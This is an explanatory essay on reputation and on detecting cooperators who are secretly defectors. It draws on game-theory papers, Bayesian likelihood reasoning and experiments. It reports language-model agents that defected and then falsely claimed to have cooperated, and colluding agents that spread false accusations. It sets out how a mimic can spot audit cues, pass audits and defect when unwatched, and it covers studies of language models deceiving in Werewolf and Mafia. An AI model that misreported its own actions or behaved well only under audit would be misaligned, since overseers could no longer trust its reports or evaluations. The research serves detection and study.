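In practice, a match may fail even when both players cooperate. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, assume that a match in which both players cooperate succeeds with probability *p*, and that any other match fails. Players see their partner's earlier successes and failures, but not the causes.

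The best policy in the paper is a forgiving form of contagion. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a permanent defector with a probability just high enough that players do not gain by defecting on purpose. Some honest players become defectors this way. Others then refuse to cooperate with them, so those matches fail too and damage the records of more honest players.

Let *g* be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, divided by what mutual cooperation adds to mutual defection. The share of players who are still cooperators is at most

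μ = (1 + *g*)/2 + √[((1 + *g*)/2)² − *g*/*p*].

Cooperation happens only when two cooperators meet, so the group gets μ² of the full benefit. A fixed pair who always play each other can get 1 − *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 points instead of 3, and mutual defection earns 1, *g* is one quarter:

| Honest matches that fail | Large group | Large group whose members can refuse a match | Fixed pair |
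|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| 30% | 65% | 80% | 89% |

Refusing a match helps because it does not count as a failure, so meeting someone with a bad record no longer hurts an honest player's own record. With the usual payoffs, *g* is 1, and the large group cannot sustain any cooperation if even a few honest matches fail. But a fixed pair with a 10% failure rate would still get 89% of the benefit.

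These figures assume that players expect to stay a long time and that partners never settle for an outcome when another stable one would be better for both. Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that without the second assumption, a large group can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair.

### Building up a record and spending it

When the rule for judging players is known, a mimic can earn a good record and then use it to exploit partners. Suppose a player cooperates in 100 matches and defects in the next 10. A partner who sees two randomly chosen moves from this record has an 83% chance of seeing no defection. In Heller and Mohlin's main model, such a spree does not benefit the player, because only the average payoff over an endless future counts, but it can benefit a mimic that will leave soon.

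Showing the latest moves instead would expose the mimic after its first defection. Heller and Mohlin find that this kind of record makes full cooperation possible under the same conditions. But if partners see only the last two moves, the mimic can again hide its earlier defections by cooperating in two matches.

No record deters players from defecting on the last occasion. Zhu and colleagues prove that if self-interested players know how many periods remain, they defect in all of them, even when everyone can see everything. The reasoning works backward from the last period, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Fudenberg and Wolitzky avoid this problem by letting players leave at random, so nobody knows which match will be their last.

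### Returning under a new name

A cheat can also abandon a bad record by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much a group loses when players can do this. In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each period and newcomers replace them. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, and mutual defection earns each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name.

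If players cannot change their names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. A cheat can escape this punishment by returning under a new name, as a newcomer, where name changes are possible. Everyone could instead defect forever after any defection, but then a single mistake would destroy cooperation.

A better solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets a player with a good record, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. For α = 10%, the numbers work out as follows, ignoring mistakes:

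1. Established players must defect against newcomers 58% of the time.
2. A newcomer then averages −0.05 points in the first period, while an established player averages 1.06, a difference of 1.11.
3. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the group next period, so the expected loss from starting again is 0.9 × 1.11, or 1 point.
4. This equals the 1 point that a defection gains, so cheating and changing names does not pay.

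The dues are partly a transfer, but the two players in such a match earn 1 point between them instead of a possible 2. The group therefore loses α/(2 − α) of the benefit of cooperation, or 5.3% in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, so honest newcomers have to accept lower payoffs because they look the same as cheats.

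Friedman and Resnick quote an account of an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, where one member deceived the others for months. When the group found out, many parents stopped posting. The others agreed to let a coordinator check that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym. An intermediary checks that the person has not already received one, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the new pseudonym without seeing it. Other members can check the signature, but nobody can link the pseudonym to the person. This removes the need for dues, though a cheat could still get several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's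 identities.

Permanent names don't guarantee honest ratings. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative ratings when deserved, apparently because users feared getting them in return.

### Gossip among people and language models

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues in which people decided whom to help. When they could not observe someone's behaviour themselves, they relied on gossip about that person, even though it was not always accurate.

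Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among language models. In each period, one agent decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another. No two agents met twice, so none could return a favour directly. In the version with gossip, the agent that had been helped or refused posted a public message about the other, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers instructed agents to maximise their own long-term payoff. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

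| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Results varied widely across runs for some models, with standard errors of 24 percentage points for Qwen3 and 22 for Gemini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. When the agents knew how long the game would last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the chat models kept helping.

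Cooperation also depended on the content of the messages. It fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without telling the agents what these meant. Even when the researchers told the agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

Zhu and colleagues also added agents that attacked the system. One always defected and posted nothing, and the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because the ordinary agents compared the accusations with their own experience and discounted those that contradicted it.

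In a further test, agents could post reports about their own behaviour. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed cooperative and honest. Weaker models sometimes defected and said they had cooperated, which lowered their payoffs in the long run. Zhu and colleagues also planted attackers, but these all defected from the start, so none had a good reputation to exploit.

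## How to detect a defector who looks cooperative

Gossip and public records can expose a cheat only if somebody has seen it do something an honest member would not. If a mimic behaves exactly like a cooperator in everything the group observes, which statisticians call observational equivalence, the group cannot tell them apart however much data it collects.

Bayes' rule shows why. Express a suspicion as odds, so that a suspicion of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. Each observation then changes the odds like this:

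odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation from a mimic / probability of it from a cooperator).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If mimics and cooperators are equally likely to produce each observation, the ratio is always 1, and a 1% suspicion that a player is a mimic is still 1% after a million moves.

David's program was in this position in all its matches against members. A group that can't read the programs' code can only look for small differences in behaviour, if there are any, or create a situation in which mimics and cooperators act differently.

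### Small differences

Suppose honest cooperators defect by mistake on 2% of turns, while a mimic defects on 5%. A mimic is then 2.5 times as likely as an honest cooperator to defect on a given turn, and 0.95/0.98, or 0.969, times as likely to cooperate. About 29 cooperative moves therefore offset the evidence from one defection. If a program defects five times in a match of 102 turns, the odds that it is a mimic are multiplied by 2.5⁵ × 0.969⁹⁷, or about 4.8. This raises an initial probability of 1% to less than 5%.

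To find out how long detection takes on average, it helps to use logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. Each turn played by the mimic adds an average of

0.05 ln 2.5 + 0.95 ln 0.969 ≈ 0.0163

to the logarithm of the odds. Going from 1% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801, whose logarithm is 9.19. This takes about 565 turns on average, and luck can easily make it 300 more or fewer. The standard protects honest players well, since at most one in 9,801 of them would ever look that guilty.

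The same calculation gives the time needed to detect other mimics. The last column assumes the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner who keeps cooperating. It includes only what the mimic gains beyond the points an honest player would gain by mistake.

| How often the mimic defects | Average turns to go from 1% to 99% | Extra points gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,150 | 83 |
| 5% | 565 | 34 |
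| 10% | 109 | 17 |
| 25% | 21 | 10 |

A mimic that defects rarely gains less per turn than one that defects often, but it gains more in total before the group identifies it. Partners can identify it sooner by pooling honest reports. Ten partners who do this would need about 57 turns each to catch a mimic that defects 5% of the time.

All this depends on knowing how often honest players defect by mistake. If a group assumes a rate of 2% but one of its honest members defects on more than 3.3% of turns, then as the group collects more data, its confidence that this member is a mimic will also rise past 99%.

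### Base rates

How much a failed test means also depends on how common mimics are. Imagine a test that is right 95% of the time, for mimics and loyal members alike, in a population of 10,000 with 1% mimics:

| | Number | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics | 100 | 95 |
| Loyal members | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged players, or 16%, are mimics. If the group expelled everyone flagged, it would lose about five loyal members for each mimic it removed. If the flagged players are tested again, 78% of those who fail the second test are mimics, as are 99% of those who also fail a third, but only if the errors are independent. A loyal member who failed the first test because of an odd habit will probably fail the next one for the same reason.

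The coalition of 2001 had a much higher share of mimics, with three mimics and perhaps eight loyal members. There, about 88% of the players the same test flagged would have been mimics.

### A probe for the Darwin Game

Before Mowshowitz revealed the tournament's result, a reader of *The Darwin Pregame*, his account of the preparations, guessed that someone would give the handshake and then play as a DefenseBot. The reader thought that CliqueBots could hardly punish this without losing the ability to cooperate with each other. A probe might have solved this problem. Nobody tried one in 2001, so the design below is hypothetical, and its figures are calculated from the rules of the game.

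To test for mimics, a CliqueBot withholds the handshake in a random share of its matches by opening with 2, 3, 2 instead of 2, 0, 2. If its opponent gives the handshake, the CliqueBot then plays 2 and waits. A loyal member treats it as an outsider and plays 3 on every turn. A program like David's tries to cooperate, so it soon plays a 2. If it chooses who starts with the 3 the same way Mowshowitz's program does, it does so within two turns. The game has no random errors, so a single 2 proves that the opponent is a mimic.

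The disadvantage is that loyal members sometimes probe each other. The table shows what two of them score together in a 102-turn match.

| | Neither probes | One probes | Both probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 500 | 506 | 8 |
| With a second signal | 500 | 504 | 450 |

Under the original agreement, a pair with one prober wastes slightly fewer points than usual, because the 0 in the handshake loses a lot of points and the two don't have to settle who starts with the 3. But the prober gets only 205 of the 506 points. If both members probe, each classifies the other as an outsider, and they fight for the rest of the match.

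A second signal mostly solves both problems. A prober plays 0 on turn 13, and from turn 14 members cooperate with any opponent that did. The member that has been attacking then accepts the smaller share for nine turns, which evens their scores. If every member probes in one match in seven, a loyal pair loses about 9 points on average under the original agreement and almost nothing with the second signal.

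A prober that has caught a mimic can play 5 on every remaining turn, so the mimic scores nothing whatever it does. The mimic then ends the match with at most 9 points, instead of the 252 it would have got by passing the probe.

The author of a mimic who knows about this rule can avoid the punishment by having the program attack every apparent outsider until turn 13. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the pool. With 25% CliqueBots, 3% mimics, 31% FoldBots and 41% DefenseBots, attacking outsiders loses the mimic an average of 0.87 points a turn, or 8.7 over ten turns. Failing a probe loses it 243 points, but only when it meets a CliqueBot that happens to be probing. If CliqueBots probe in a share *p* of their matches, the mimic does better by attacking when

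0.25 × *p* × 243 > 8.7,

so *p* must be at least 14%. By moving the second signal to a later turn, the coalition can force mimics to attack for longer, but its members then have to probe more often:

| Turns for which a mimic must attack | Matches in which members must probe | Average loss to a loyal pair, out of 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 0 |
| 20 | 29% | 7 |
| 30 | 43% | 26 |
| 40 | 57% | 64 |

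The losses come mainly from matches in which both members probe. No rate of probing could force a mimic to attack for the whole match in this pool, because the required rate would be above 100%. So the reader was partly right. A coalition could have enforced a tenth of its agreement at almost no loss, but it could not have enforced all of it.

Each member would also score slightly higher by leaving the probing to the others. When members probe in one match in seven, probing a loyal partner lowers a member's score by about 2 points.

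### Random audits

The probe is a random audit. An audit deters cheating if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain from cheating.

In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) gives a player who meets a cooperator 0.1 points for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, and a defector who is caught loses 0.4. Defecting therefore gains an extra 0.1 points but risks 0.4, so a group must catch more than a quarter of all defections to make them unprofitable. If an audit detects only two thirds of the defections it examines, the group has to audit more than 37.5% of meetings.

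This assumes that mimics cannot tell when an audit is taking place. Suppose the group audits one meeting in ten, and some detail of the situation appears in 80% of audits but only 20% of ordinary meetings. A mimic that notices the detail can work out that the chance of an audit is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%.

This is more than a quarter, so it cooperates. When the detail is missing, the chance is only 3%, so it defects. The mimic therefore passes 80% of audits but cooperates in only 20% of ordinary meetings. A group that looked only at the audits would greatly overestimate how often the mimic cooperates.

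If the group removed the detail, the mimic would put the chance of an audit at 10% in every meeting, so it would always defect and fail every audit. If the group also audited more than a quarter of meetings, the mimic would always cooperate. Rare audits that mimics can't recognise therefore identify them. Frequent ones make mimics cooperate and pass every audit, so the group can't tell them from cooperators, and they will start defecting if the audits stop.

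### Inferring strategies from moves

A program that remembers its opponents can also probe them at the start of play. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, designed an "information player" for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For its first ten moves against a new opponent, it ignores its score and chooses the moves that will reveal the most about how the opponent responds. It then estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a turn.

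The ten moves also serve as a handshake. They follow a fixed rule that depends only on the moves both players have already seen, so an information player can predict what another information player would do. Without random errors, the first wrong move exposes a stranger, usually within three moves. With errors, the program uses likelihood ratios, starting from its estimate of how common information players are in the population.

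Lee and colleagues tested how well a program could tell other strategies from its own kind when one move in twenty was flipped at random. After ten moves, the program perfectly identified opponents that always cooperated or always defected. The hardest opponent to recognise was a generous relative of the extortion strategies. The program could identify 98% of these opponents if it was allowed to wrongly reject 10% of its own kind.

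Passing the test is weaker evidence when information players are rare. In a population of 100 with only two information players, each would mistake about two of the 98 strangers for its own kind and have a 90% chance of recognising the other information player. Fewer than a third of the opponents that passed the test would be real information players.

After the first ten moves, the information player cooperates with its own kind and chooses the best strategy it can find against everyone else. It is a CliqueBot that often cooperates with strangers while its own kind is rare, and defects against them once its own kind is in the majority. Lee and colleagues tested it against six well-known strategies in populations of 100, with at least 10,000 simulations for each pairing, and none of the six ever displaced it. A single information player took over from tit-for-tat 44 times as often as it would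 have by chance.

None of these six strategies was designed to pass as an information player, but Lee and colleagues mention such mimicry as a possible weakness. Anyone who knows the rule for the first ten moves can calculate them, so a mimic could pass the test as easily as David's program gave the handshake. If it then defected against its partners, the likelihood ratios would eventually expose it. But when honest players make mistakes on 5% of moves, a mimic that defects only slightly more often could go undetected for a very long time.

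The same method can detect extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 defects on 2 of every 13 turns that follow mutual cooperation. If honest players defect by mistake on 2% of turns, a partner would need to observe just under 50 such turns, on average, to raise its suspicion from 1% to 99%. With a factor of 1.1, the extortioner defects on only 4% of turns against an unconditional cooperator. A partner who only counted its defections would need about 1,160 turns.

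### Inferring what a player values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that tries to infer what others value. Their Bayesian Reciprocator adds its partner's payoff to its own, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. If that probability is 50%, it will give up 1 point to give the partner 3, because it counts those 3 points as 1.5.

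In the paper's simplest setting, the Reciprocator starts with a 50% belief that a partner is also a Reciprocator, a 25% belief that it is selfish and values only its own payoff, and a 25% belief that it is an altruist and always values everyone's payoff equally. Players choose the wrong action 2.5% of the time. By the paper's formula, if a new partner refuses to give up 1 point so that another player gains 3, the Reciprocator's belief that the partner is selfish rises from 25% to about 96%.

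If the partner gives, the result is less clear. The selfish type becomes very unlikely, but a Reciprocator and an altruist would both have given. The Reciprocator is now about two thirds sure that the partner is of its own type, and more gifts of the same kind cannot raise this much further. A gift that requires a larger sacrifice can separate the two. An altruist would give up 4 points so that its partner gains 5, but a Reciprocator that is two thirds sure of its partner would not, because it values those 5 points at only 3.3.

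The simulations used games whose costs and benefits varied constantly, so such choices came up by chance. The Reciprocator identified selfish partners within a few interactions but took longer to tell altruists from its own type. It learned faster when it could watch other players' interactions, because altruists kept helping players known to be selfish.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it. This holds for a player that has to behave like one in every situation. But the selfish players in their simulations chose whatever earned most in the current game, so they never built up trust to exploit later, as the selfish player of Kreps and colleagues does by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end. A mimic could also behave well only when others were watching. In the simulations, inference worked well against players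 that did not try to defeat it, even when actions went wrong fairly often, but it was more sensitive to mistakes in what players observed. When players had to rely on watching others and misperceived at least 7.5% of actions, selfish players did best.

### People who are generous when someone knows

People who look equally generous can also behave differently once they are given a new option. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had students at Carnegie Mellon University divide $10 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The stranger could not refuse or retaliate, but would learn about the game and the decision.

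After the students had decided, but before the strangers knew anything, the experimenters let the students take $9 instead, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. Nobody should accept this offer based on the money alone, because a selfish person would do better by keeping the whole $10, and a generous one by keeping $9 and giving $1.

| | Stranger would learn about the game | Stranger would never learn about it |
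|---|---|---|
| Students who divided the money | 61 | 24 |
| Gave something at first | 43 | 13 |
| Then took the $9 | 20 | 1 |

Of the 43 students who had decided to give something in the ordinary game, 17 took the $9 and left the stranger with nothing. The size of their original gifts would not have identified them, because it had almost no relation to whether a student took the $9.

In the private version, strangers received any gift as an unexplained extra payment. The students faced the same decision and the same offer, but only one accepted. This makes it unlikely that students in the other version had accepted just because the experimenters offered, or to avoid a difficult choice. They apparently cared about what the stranger would know.

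These students were not mimics in David's sense. They had promised nothing, and three who had planned to keep all $10 gave up a dollar just so that the stranger would not find out. A selfish mimic would not give up money for the good opinion of someone who can't punish it. The experiment also does not show that all generosity is for appearance. Of the 61 students in the ordinary game, 26 gave something and did not take the way out, and about half of the students in the private version gave money that the stranger could not trace to them.

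People are only moderately good at recognising false signals directly. According to Goodman, earlier studies found that people detect about two thirds of imitations, whether fake laughter, lies, false accents or pretended willingness to cooperate. If they also correctly identify honest people two thirds of the time, a suspicion is weak evidence. In a group with 1% mimics, only about 2% of suspects would be mimics. In a group of eleven with three mimics, 43% of suspects would be.

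### Goodman's problem of opportunity

Goodman argues that a high rate of cooperation does not show that a population consists of cooperators, because some people may cooperate only because they have had no safe opportunity to cheat. This challenges a well-known theory of human evolution, in which groups that punished cheats outcompeted others and their members came to prefer cooperation for its own sake.

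In three simulations, 100 individuals met in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, cooperators recognised and punished all defectors, and nearly everyone cooperated. In the second, mimics tried to pass as cooperators and then defect. Each individual had one score for mimicry and another for detecting it. A mimic whose mimicry score was too low to deceive its partner cooperated for that meeting. In the third, some mimics could also defect without their partner finding out.

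| Simulation | Typical share of cooperative actions | Individuals whose default was to defect |
|---|---|---|
| All defectors visible | Nearly 100% | Very few |
| Mimics | 82% | Usually the majority |
| Mimics that can defect unseen | 60% | Nearly all, most of the time |

In the third simulation, most actions were cooperative even though almost everyone would have defected if they could have, so an observer who counted only cooperative actions would have badly misjudged the population.

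However, the model assumes much of this result. Mimics cooperate whenever a partner is good enough at detecting them, so they must know how good the partner is before they choose. Real cheats often misjudge the risk, and their mistakes give others evidence. For simplicity, Goodman also left out memory, reputation and partner choice, which are the usual ways for a group to use such evidence. He expects hidden cheating to take other forms when they are present, but did not test this.

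Goodman answers several objections, including that people internalise the norms of successful groups and so really come to prefer cooperation. He replies that this may be true of some people, but disguised defection would let others prosper among them, and people are good at justifying their own violations.

Another objection is that successful cheats would attract imitators until hardly any honest people were left to exploit, and cooperators would then return. Goodman replies that people can't copy cheating they can't see, because a successful cheat looks like a cooperator. But in his simulation, offspring inherit the ability to defect unseen, and that ability spreads to nearly everyone. His reply therefore relies on learning by imitation, which the simulation doesn't include. He partly acknowledges this by suggesting such learning for future models.

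A third objection is that the most important problems of cooperation involve large groups rather than pairs. He answers that hiding may be even easier in a large group.

A group that only wants cooperative behaviour may not need to know why its members cooperate until their opportunities to cheat change, for instance because the group grows or stops checking. Past behaviour is then a poor guide unless it includes occasions when cheating was safe. Goodman suggests experiments that give only some participants a hidden chance to defect.

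### Language models as detectors

Researchers have also tested whether language models can identify deceptive players from what those players say. In Werewolf and Mafia, two versions of the same party game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. The hidden players therefore have to talk like ordinary ones.

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese by 12 language models. After they adjusted for model and statement length, wolves used slightly more language expressing certainty, and slightly more expressing uncertainty, than ordinary villagers. Five models acting as judges were correct roughly 61% to 70% of the time.

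If such a judge were equally accurate for wolves and villagers, it would need 27 to 97 statements on average to raise a suspicion from 1% to 99%. This estimate assumes that its errors are independent, which is unlikely when one player makes all the statements.

The judges may also have recognised something other than lying. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, and wolves have more information than villagers and a different goal. In a further test, Cui and colleagues told six models that they were wolves but asked them to speak with a villager's aims. The models' language still became more certain and more emotionally emphatic, so being told they were wolves was apparently enough to affect how they spoke.

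*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared how well language models and people deceive in the game Mafia. GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 games between people, and guessed who the hidden players were. It was less accurate on the GPT-4o games, which Kao takes as a sign that the models deceived better. But the detector may have found human conversation easier to interpret, or people may have given clues unrelated to the quality of their lies. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models deceive or detect deception.
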